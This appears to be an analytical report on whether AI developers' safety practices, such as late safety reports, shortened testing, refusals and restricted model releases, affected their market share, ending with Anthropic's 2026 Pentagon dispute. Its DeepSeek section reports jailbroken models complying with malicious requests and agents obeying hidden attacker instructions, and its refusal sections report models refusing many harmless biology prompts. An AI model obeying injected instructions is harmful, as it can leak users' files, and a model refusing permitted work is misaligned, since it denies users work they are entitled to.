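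OpenAI also shortened its tests. According to people who spoke to the Financial Times, testers had about six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. One tester called the haste "reckless". METR, a research group that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, had three weeks with o3 and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal more. It also received an earlier version than the one OpenAI released, though OpenAI said the two were "basically identical".

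The table sets these releases against each assistant's share of web visits, using the nearest months for which Momentic gives figures.

| Release | What was late, missing or shortened | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | No safety report months later | 1.0% (February) | 2.6% (May) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Safety report weeks late | 5.6% (February) | 7.6% (May) |
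| GPT-4.1 and o3, April 2025 | No safety report for GPT-4.1, shorter tests for o3 | 76.5% (February) | 79.0% (May) |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No safety report at launch | 2.6% (May) | 2.4% (October) |
| Gemini Deep Think upgrade, February 2026 | No new risk evaluations published | 23.3% (January) | 27.4% (April) |

Four of the five rows show a gain, which could suggest that skipping documents helps developers gain users, although ChatGPT's gain came entirely from DeepSeek's decline. DeepSeek's share of visits fell from 12.1% in February 2025 to 6.3% in May. Among the six assistants other than DeepSeek, ChatGPT's share fell from 87% to 84%. So there is no sign that shorter tests won OpenAI users, though it might have lost more share if it had released o3 later.

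The other gains have simpler explanations too. Grok had hardly any web traffic before Grok 3. A better model and a new website would have attracted visitors with or without a system card. Gemini's fastest growth in 2025 came in September, according to Similarweb (2026), about five months after Google published the late report. Gemini's share was also rising well before the Deep Think upgrade.

ChatGPT's share fell from 64.5% in January 2026 to 54.7% in April because Gemini and Claude grew. Monthly visits to ChatGPT stayed between 5.35 billion and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but few people who use a chatbot's website would have followed a dispute about a programming model.

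These comparisons could easily miss a small effect because the figures are months apart and every developer changed its products in between. GPT-4.1 was at first available only through OpenAI's programming interface, so even a strong reaction among its customers would barely have shown up in web visits. A customer who stopped using ChatGPT over a missing document would also have had trouble finding an alternative with a better record that spring, since Google and xAI had fallen short too. Still, the figures make a large reaction among ordinary users unlikely.

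### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

DeepSeek discloses more than its American rivals in some ways and less in others. Anyone can download its models, and its papers explain in detail how it trained them. But R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, came without a system card reporting tests of whether it helps users with weapons or hacking. DeepSeek added a safety assessment when Nature published its R1 paper that September. DeepSeek also did not sign the Seoul commitments, though Zhipu, another Chinese developer, did.

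In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the most secure of these models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hidden instructions from an attacker. The US government treats China as a rival in AI, so its choice of tests calls for some caution, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

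The second finding concerns DeepSeek's own customers, because an agent that obeys an attacker's instructions could send their files to a stranger. A well-informed buyer would therefore have a selfish reason to avoid such an agent.

However, most of DeepSeek's decline came before the evaluation. Its share of web visits fell from 12.1% in February 2025 to 6.3% in May, as the excitement over R1 faded. It has stayed between 3.2% and 4.3% since August 2025, the month before the evaluation. The release of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 did not bring a lasting recovery, and DeepSeek's share was 3.5% in October.

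DeepSeek's app continued to lose American users after the evaluation. Apptopia (2026) estimated that its daily users in the United States fell 36%, from 179,000 in September 2025 to 114,000 in March 2026. The test results may have contributed, but the app was already losing users steadily, and Gemini and Claude were gaining users over the same period.

DeepSeek's popularity also varies enormously between countries, although its safety record is the same everywhere.

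| Country | DeepSeek's share of web visits to seven assistants, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | 73.2% |
| Russia | 32.1% |
| Germany | 1.9% |
| United Kingdom | 1.0% |
| Japan | 0.1% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their assistants in China or Russia, which explains much of the pattern. The count also excludes other Chinese assistants such as Doubao, which is larger than DeepSeek in China. In other countries, people may avoid DeepSeek because they don't trust a Chinese company with their data, regardless of what they know about its tests. Car buyers also judged companies by nationality after the Volkswagen scandal.

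Visits to DeepSeek's website are a poor measure of how much its open-weight models are used, because businesses can run them elsewhere. On OpenRouter, the marketplace that Fradkin studied, Chinese open-weight models grew from about 1% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. By 2026 businesses on Ramp were using them too, mostly alongside Anthropic's models. So software developers were adopting Chinese models in large numbers while American consumers were leaving DeepSeek's app.

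Price is the most obvious reason for the difference. In October 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $10 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A consumer using a free chatbot saves nothing by choosing DeepSeek, but a company that generates a billion tokens of output a month would pay $3,480 instead of $20,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. A company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers also avoids sending its data to China, though the model remains just as easy for an attacker to manipulate unless the company adds safeguards.

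## Have AI developers that held back lost users?

Google demonstrated a chatbot 18 months before ChatGPT appeared but did not release it to most of the public. OpenAI took a lead that Google has since narrowed but not closed. Other developers that waited seem to have lost less, and Anthropic kept growing in 2026 while it restricted its strongest model. Most of them also had reasons to wait that had little to do with safety, such as a shortage of computing power or a profitable business to protect.

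### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021. In August 2022, it began letting a limited number of people try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations. Google still offered no general chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Executives replied that a chatbot could give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which cites a CNBC report. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Gizmodo reported that the executives also feared a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products.

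These reasons concern Google's reputation more than harm to strangers. They also explain why two companies with similar technology could choose differently. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm is more likely to wait if it would lose more from an accident, and Google had far more to lose than OpenAI.

The fear was reasonable. In February 2023, Google rushed out an advertisement for its own chatbot, Bard, that contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to its first public users in March, nearly four months after ChatGPT, which had by then reached an estimated 100 million monthly users.

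Caution was probably only part of the explanation. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on them. Mollman (2023) reports in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that in March 2023 the head of Bard was still assuring employees that the chatbot was "not search". Many early reviewers also preferred ChatGPT to Bard, so Google may not have had an equally good product ready.

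Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Google was still far behind. According to Sensor Tower figures in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, ChatGPT had 65.3% of assistant users in December 2024 and Gemini, Bard's successor, had 18.2%. By May 2026 the shares were 46.4% and 27.7%, so ChatGPT went from having 3.6 times as many users as Gemini to 1.7 times as many. Google's own count of monthly Gemini app users rose from 750 million at the end of 2025 (*Google closing in on OpenAI in AI race*, 2026) to 950 million in July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*, 2026).

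Google has caught up more in the number of users than in how much they use its AI, and it had Android to help. A start-up that waited as long might never have caught up.

Market share also does not reflect the loss of staff over the delay. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built an earlier chatbot at Google, left in 2021, reportedly because the company would not release it. They founded Character.AI, and in 2024 Google licensed that company's technology and rehired them in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

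### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. While it studied how people might misuse the tool, it filtered violent and sexual content and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. On 22 August a London start-up, Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model it had developed with researchers in Munich and at the start-up Runway. Anyone could download it, change it and run it on a good home computer. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later.

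OpenAI said at that point that more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day with DALL-E 2. Stability AI said in October that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded or licensed Stable Diffusion, and that its own app had over a million registered users. The stock-image company Everypixel estimated in August 2023 that people had made about 15 billion images with AI, 12.6 billion of them with tools based on Stable Diffusion and 916 million with DALL-E 2. The DALL-E 2 figure equals 458 days at 2 million images a day, so Everypixel probably extrapolated from OpenAI's old number. Even if the true DALL-E 2 total were three times as high, tools based on Stable Diffusion would be far ahead.

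A five-week head start can hardly explain a gap that large a year later. Stable Diffusion was free and other companies could build it into their products, whereas OpenAI charged for DALL-E 2 once users had spent their free credits. OpenAI would have faced the same competition if it had opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in April. It might also have had trouble serving all those users, because every image used OpenAI's own computing power.

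Stability AI earned little from this use, because people who ran the model on their own machines usually paid it nothing. Investors had valued the company at about $1 billion in October 2022. In the first quarter of 2024 it reportedly took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned that March. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left to start a competitor, Black Forest Labs, and new investors rescued Stability AI in June.

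OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT in 2023. After an upgrade in March 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in a week. That is about 100 million a day, 50 times DALL-E 2's rate when its waiting list ended. OpenAI's slow start in images did it no lasting harm. Stability AI was popular early on but did not build a lasting business from it.

### Voice cloning

The early seller did keep its lead in voice cloning, which uses a short recording to imitate a person's voice. The start-up ElevenLabs opened its tool to the public in January 2023. Within days people were using it to make celebrities appear to say hateful things, and the company limited cloning to paying customers. A year later, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account of the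 person who had made the recording with its software. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion that same month.

OpenAI had developed a similar tool, Voice Engine, in late 2022 that needed only 15 seconds of speech. When OpenAI described it publicly in March 2024, only a small group of partners had access, and the company said it was holding back a wider release because of the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. A year later, OpenAI had still not released it widely.

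Caution is a more convincing explanation here than in the other two cases. Voice Engine worked, and OpenAI already used it for ChatGPT's ready-made voices. The company withheld only the ability to copy a new voice, which is the part criminals want.

But withholding voice cloning also cost OpenAI little revenue. ElevenLabs had reached about $330 million in annualized revenue by the end of 2025. Taking all of those sales would have increased OpenAI's annualized revenue, about $25 billion in early 2026, by 1.3%. Cloning alone would have added less, because ElevenLabs also sells dubbing and ready-made voices. ElevenLabs would have had to give up a central part of its business to make the same decision.

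### How users judge refusals

A developer can also hold back within a product it already sells by training the model to decline some requests. Users dislike these refusals, and researchers can measure how much on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or a tie.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests. He trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those due to a lack of ability or information. He also counted answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task.

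| Type of answer | Share of contests won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | not applicable |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 27% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won more often when OpenAI's moderation software had flagged the request as harmful (11%) than when it had not (7%). But 70% of ethical refusals were to requests the software had not flagged, such as mild jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Longer refusals also did better than shorter ones.

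The penalty per refusal is large, but only 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals. A 28-point gap in win rate on those answers would therefore lower a typical model's overall win rate by about 0.7 points, which a small improvement in its other answers could offset.

A vote has no consequences for the voter, and it does not show whether a refusal makes anyone leave. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used records of real conversations with 15 models to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The comparison covered only requests that carried at least a slight risk. Kireyev treated it as a natural experiment because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes fulfil an almost identical one.

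He could make a precise estimate in 13 samples, each pairing one model with one group of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The drop was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

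Simple comparisons exaggerate the damage from refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway. For the model Koala, adjusting for the content of the request cut the gap from 21 points to 3, too small to distinguish from chance. The effect also varies by user group, with a drop of 7.6 points after a refusal among GPT-4o's general users but 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests. In a GPT-3.5 sample, users tried again or pushed harder for the same thing in 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal.

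These figures track users only within a single conversation, so those who gave up may have come back later. The models are also old, and the websites attracted enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products.

More recent work suggests that the wording of a refusal matters. Participants in the *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) experiment were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. Where refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Seeing refusals did not significantly change how participants rated the other answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought its answer was, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. A developer may therefore be able to keep a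 strict rule and lose fewer users by refusing more helpfully.

### Do stricter models have smaller shares?

In 2025 ChatGPT generally refused more requests than Grok did, but it had many times Grok's audience. Its strictness clearly did not prevent its success, though it did not cause it either. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scored models on 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually refuse, with a higher score generally meaning fewer refusals. The scores were 51 for Grok 4, 24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 for GPT-5, the model ChatGPT ran on.

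Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same website as Pasch to estimate how refusals affect market shares in *User preferences for large language model refusals*. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but kept larger shares because their answers were better. Their refusals allowed weaker open-source models to attract people with risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that a single refusal policy for all developers could remove this advantage and concentrate the market further. In their model, a strict developer loses some business, but mainly risky requests.

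Those requests can come from valuable customers. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested frontier models on biology research prompts and found that they refused about 30% overall. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones. A biologist who gets that many refusals has good reason to try another supplier. But biologists are a small part of ChatGPT's audience, so losing them would barely change its share of users.

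### Character.AI without teenagers

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional or famous characters, went further than refusing particular requests and barred under-18s from open-ended chat. Several families had sued the company over the suicides of teenagers who used its chatbots. It announced the ban in October 2025, amid these lawsuits and pressure from regulators (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited under-18s to two hours a day, then cut them off on 25 November. Its chief executive presented the decision as painful and as an example for the industry.

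The company had about 20 million monthly users at the time and said that about 10% were minors, according to Origo's *Végleg kitiltja a tiniket a népszerű MI chatbot* (2025). The true share may have been higher, since children can lie about their age. Dataconomy (2025) reported that use by teenagers had already fallen noticeably after earlier safeguards. If every declared minor had left and nobody had replaced them, about 18 million users would have remained. In March 2026 the company claimed almost 20 million, according to ABC Color's *Character.AI* (2026).

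Reports conflict on how many users Character.AI had when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) gives more than 20 million monthly users, while Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* gives roughly 12 million active users. If the first figure is right, the ban had no lasting effect on the total. If the second is right, the company had lost 40% of its users, four times the declared share of minors, so something else must have driven many adults away. Several changes could explain this. Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025, and by 2026 users were complaining about limits on use, changes to the models and an increase in advertisements, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment*.

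Character.AI's revenue kept growing after the ban on teenagers and peaked nine months later, at $5.3 million a month in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. Computing alone cost $56.1 million between January and August, an average of $7 million a month, which was more than the company earned in its best month. Character.AI therefore went bankrupt because its long conversations cost more to run than its users and advertisers paid, not because of the ban.

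Character.ai's earlier lack of safeguards may have done the company more harm. It blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and hoped to use the proceedings to settle the remaining claims by families, American states and foreign regulators. Courts and officials were penalising the company for the missing safeguards, although its users had not.

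### Anthropic's restricted Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but judged the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding software weaknesses. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first, and later extended the programme to about 150 more. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the first public model of the same class, as Fortune (2026) reported. That day it also gave approved partners Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

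The public therefore waited nine weeks. Anthropic has not published what the delay cost, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Are AI's Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?*, reports that in early May Anthropic was on track to make more than $30 billion in 2026, or about $2.5 billion a month. In July, Fable 5 made up 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's tokens in Ramp's sample of businesses. If a public Mythos had earned the same share of Anthropic's total revenue from April, two months of sales would have come to about $570 million, or 2% of the year's total.

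The real loss was probably smaller, and could have been close to zero, because many of those customers bought Anthropic's older models while they waited. Computing power may also have limited sales. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge separately for it until supply caught up. A company that is short of computing power cannot earn much more by releasing a demanding model sooner. The shortage also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to start with a few customers, however dangerous it thought the model was.

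However, 11.4% may understate what an unrestricted Mythos could have earned while no other model matched it. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for the preview, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide. Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, *Behold Mythos!* reports. Rivals also kept releasing models during the wait. GPT-5.5 doubled the revenue of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in less than a week, according to Kantrowitz. Some of that money might have gone to Anthropic if Mythos had been on general sale.

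Anthropic's overall growth shows no sign of damage. Sensor Tower put Claude's share of assistant users at 3% in December 2025 and 10.3% in May 2026, when the public still could not use Mythos. But much of that growth probably came before April, and it followed heavy advertising and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

The restriction may even have created demand, since businesses spent two months reading about a model they could not buy. Fable 5's July sales are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with customers wanting the best model available. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to compare Fable 5 with a similar model that launched without the wait.

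Businesses outside the programme still cannot buy the least restricted version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, only a small set of vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic did not control all of the timing, because export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a period and the company restored it to a set of American organizations only after the government approved. Splitting one model into two products lets Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities to everyone and withhold the few that worry it most, which costs far less than keeping the whole model off the market.

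## Did Anthropic gain or lose customers by refusing the Pentagon's terms?

In 2026 Anthropic lost most of the US military's business and an unknown number of defence contractors, but gained far more customers elsewhere. The dispute almost certainly brought a rush of people to the Claude app for some days. Its effect on business customers is much harder to establish, because Anthropic was already winning them at an increasing rate before it refused the Pentagon's terms.

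### The refusal and the label

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording. Amodei refused on 26 February.

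The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company lost its Pentagon contract. The dispute had begun in negotiations over a $200 million contract (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified military work. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, but it soon had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

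On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier and forbid contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under the first law on 26 March, and in August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, and upheld it in September by two votes to one. The appeals court accepted that the first law requires a bad motive on the supplier's part but held that the second does not, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion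 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### What a limit on use can show

Anthropic's two prohibitions restrict what a customer may do with Claude, not how Anthropic tests models, when it releases them or what it publishes. They are stricter than the norm only if other developers allow more, which is less clear than the public dispute suggested. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits in OpenAI's deal similar to those Anthropic wanted.

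The case is still useful because so many customers heard about it. Few chatbot users have ever read a system card, and there is little sign that ordinary users noticed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development that same month. They were much more likely to notice a president publicly attacking the company. If customers hardly reacted to that, they would be unlikely to react when a developer doesn't publish a test report.

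A strong reaction would be harder to interpret, because some of those who left ChatGPT were probably not thinking about AI safety at all. Americans who use ChatGPT could themselves be the targets of mass surveillance, so they had a more selfish reason to object than they would have in a dispute over tests for biological weapons. Many were also angry about politics. Axios found people on social media citing a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump campaign group as part of their reason for leaving.

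### Uninstalls, downloads and the QuitGPT boycott

On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower estimates in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). This became the best-known figure of the dispute, but it doesn't measure how many people left ChatGPT.

A 295% rise means nearly four times as many uninstalls, but the share of users lost depends on how many people delete the app on an ordinary day. If 100 million Americans had the app and 50,000 normally deleted it each day, the rise would mean 147,500 extra deletions that Saturday, or 0.15% of users. If 500,000 normally deleted it, there would be about 1.5 million extra deletions, or 1.5% of users. Someone who deletes the app can also keep their account, continue paying and use ChatGPT in a browser.

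ChatGPT downloads also fell, by 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday, leaving them about 17% below Friday's level. Claude downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, slightly more than doubling in two days. Another analytics firm, Appfigures, put Saturday's rise at 88% and estimated that Claude had passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time. *Tko pobjeđuje u utrci AI chatbotova?*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, gives figures that still put ChatGPT ahead that day. Claude did reach first place in Apple's US app store.

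The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but their count included people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website. Even if all 1.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT, that would have been about 0.14% of its monthly users worldwide. By Sensor Tower's count, ChatGPT had more users in May than in December, so the boycott at most slowed its growth.

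Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the first week of March, or more than 7 million over the week. That is a large number for an app that had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter, though many people open an account and never return.

Claude was also growing quickly among consumers before the refusal. Mreža reports that Claude's share of daily US users across seven chatbot apps rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February. If the February figure is a monthly average, the dispute can explain very little of the rise. The last two days of February could have raised the average that much on their own only if Claude's share on those days was about 36%, close to ChatGPT's 42%.

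The dispute may have mattered more from March onwards. Claude's share of assistant users worldwide more than tripled between December and May, so it kept many of the people it gained that spring. No published figures show how many of them came because of the dispute.

### Businesses were already moving to Claude

Ramp's monthly count of which AI firms its customers pay is the best record of what businesses did. The table begins in October 2025, when Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put Anthropic at 14.3%. A few of the table's figures are calculated from the changes Ramp announced. Ramp changed its method starting with the May figures, so the two sets of April figures are not comparable.

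| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in points | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | +2.1 | 35.8% |
| November | 15.1% | +0.8 | 34.8% |
| December | 16.7% | +1.6 | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | 34.4% |
| March | 30.6% | +6.2 | 35.2% |
| April, old method | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% |
| April, new method | 38.5% | not available | 39.6% |
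| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% |
| September | 43.7% | −0.1 | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% |

Anthropic's monthly gain grew from 0.8 points in November to 1.6 in December, 2.8 in January and 4.9 in February. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms two days before the end of February, so nearly all of that acceleration came before his refusal. First-time buyers had also begun to shift toward Anthropic. According to AI Productivity (2026), OpenAI received 60% of their spending with the two companies in early December and half by early January. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that by February Anthropic was winning about 70% of contests with OpenAI for first-time buyers.

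March brought the largest gain, 6.2 points. April's gain was smaller than February's, so the dispute may not account for all of the difference between February's gain and March's. The table gives estimates of the dispute's effect under three assumptions.

| Assumption about March and April without the dispute | Anthropic's expected share in April | Difference from the actual 34.4% |
|---|---|---|
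| Monthly gains fall back to January's 2.8 points | 30.0% | +4.4 points |
| Monthly gains stay at February's 4.9 points | 34.2% | +0.2 points |
| Monthly gains keep rising by 2.1 points a month | 40.5% | −6.1 points |

The middle assumption seems the most reasonable, and it implies that the dispute made almost no difference over the two months. But rapid growth has to slow eventually, and if it was about to slow in March, the dispute helped Anthropic. The third assumption implies that the label drove customers away, but it requires a gain of 9.1 points in April alone, which is hard to believe.

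A comparison with OpenAI doesn't show whether the refusal gained or lost Anthropic customers. OpenAI's rate hardly changed in March, when anger about its Pentagon deal was fresh, then fell by 2.9 points in April. Some businesses may have waited for their subscriptions to run out before leaving. Before the dispute, businesses were mostly adding Claude to what they already had. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI in January, and that about 4% of each company's customers cancelled in a month. In May, Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. That could reflect a boycott by businesses, but the figure doesn't show when or why they switched.

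### When did Anthropic overtake OpenAI?

Anthropic passed OpenAI in business adoption in May, by 41.0% to 39.5%, based on figures in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). Anthropic had risen by 2.5 points since April and OpenAI had slipped by 0.1 points, which implies that OpenAI led in April by 39.6% to 38.5%. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, published in May, had put Anthropic ahead in April by a wider margin, 34.4% to 32.3%, but a month later Ramp improved the way it tracks payments to large suppliers.

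An OpenAI spokesperson raised another objection to the comparison, telling Axios that the company's large projects are "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card" (*Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*). Ramp counts invoices as well as card payments, but its data omits many of the largest companies. Axios noted that OpenAI still expected to earn more than Anthropic in 2026.

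Anthropic's own accounts show that its growth extended well beyond Ramp's customers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) cites prospectus figures of $11.56 billion in revenue for the second quarter and $16.29 billion for the first half, implying about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue reached $16.8 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). The number of customers that had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year rose from about 950 in September 2025 to about 11,900 a year later.

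Ramp's count had nearly stopped growing by the end of the summer. In August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. Kharazian found that spending on tokens in October grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. By then, any advantage Anthropic had gained from the dispute was no longer adding many customers, but the customers it had won in the spring had not left in large numbers.

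### Coding tools, advertising or admiration?

The leading explanation for Anthropic's growth among businesses is Claude Code, its programming tool. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments* (2026) reports that by February the tool was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, a figure supplied by Anthropic, and that its business subscriptions had quadrupled since 1 January. At Uber, the share of engineers using it rose from 32% in December to 84% in March, and Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. The timing supports this explanation, because businesses were adopting the tool weeks before anyone outside the government had much reason to think about Anthropic's military contract.

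Kharazian at first gave more weight to image. In March he pointed out that OpenAI's Codex did roughly the same work as Claude Code for less money, and suggested that Claude was winning because it had become "cool". He cited the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz, who both took up Claude after the backlash against OpenAI. But he was explaining February's figures, and the backlash began on the last day of February, so it cannot have caused that month's record, though it might account for part of March's gain. By November Kharazian attributed Anthropic's rise to its coding tool and Cowork, its popular agent.

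Mreža's article attributes the Claude app's growth mainly to a better product and advertising for installs, and only secondarily to the dispute. The app had been climbing the rankings since late January, before Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. The commercial therefore did not start the rise, but it may well have added to it.

O'Brien and Toropin, by contrast, attribute the surge in downloads to people siding with Anthropic's moral stance. That is the most convincing explanation for the last days of February and the first week of March, since an advertisement from three weeks earlier would not make people delete ChatGPT the day after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Similarweb estimated that Claude's US downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that other factors may have contributed.

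New models can change what businesses buy within a few months, for reasons that affect the buyer directly and involve no moral question. Kharazian linked OpenAI's recovery in the summer to products that appealed to developers. Kitson reports that Kharazian blamed slow sales of Anthropic's Fable model on its price and its data storage rules, after Anthropic told users it would keep their data for 30 days.

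Anthropic may also have earned more goodwill than its sales show. Ramp reported in March that Anthropic was turning away business because it lacked computing power, and Claude users suffered frequent outages in the spring. Some people who wanted to reward Anthropic may have given up when they ran into a usage limit.

### What the label cost

The Pentagon's business is Anthropic's largest known loss. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The claim comes from one party to a lawsuit, and a workflow could be anything from a small office tool to a weapons programme. The wider government did not cut Anthropic off completely. Officials were still discussing using its Mythos model for sensitive work months after the label, and the September ruling does not bar Claude from other federal agencies.

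| Customer | What is known of the loss |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | Ended its contract; says it moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows by mid-June |
| Other federal agencies | Trump ordered them to stop in February; no public count of how many did |
| Lockheed Martin | Said it would look to other suppliers and expected "minimal impacts" |
| Other defence contractors | Some cut ties within a week; no public count |
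| Microsoft | Kept working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence |

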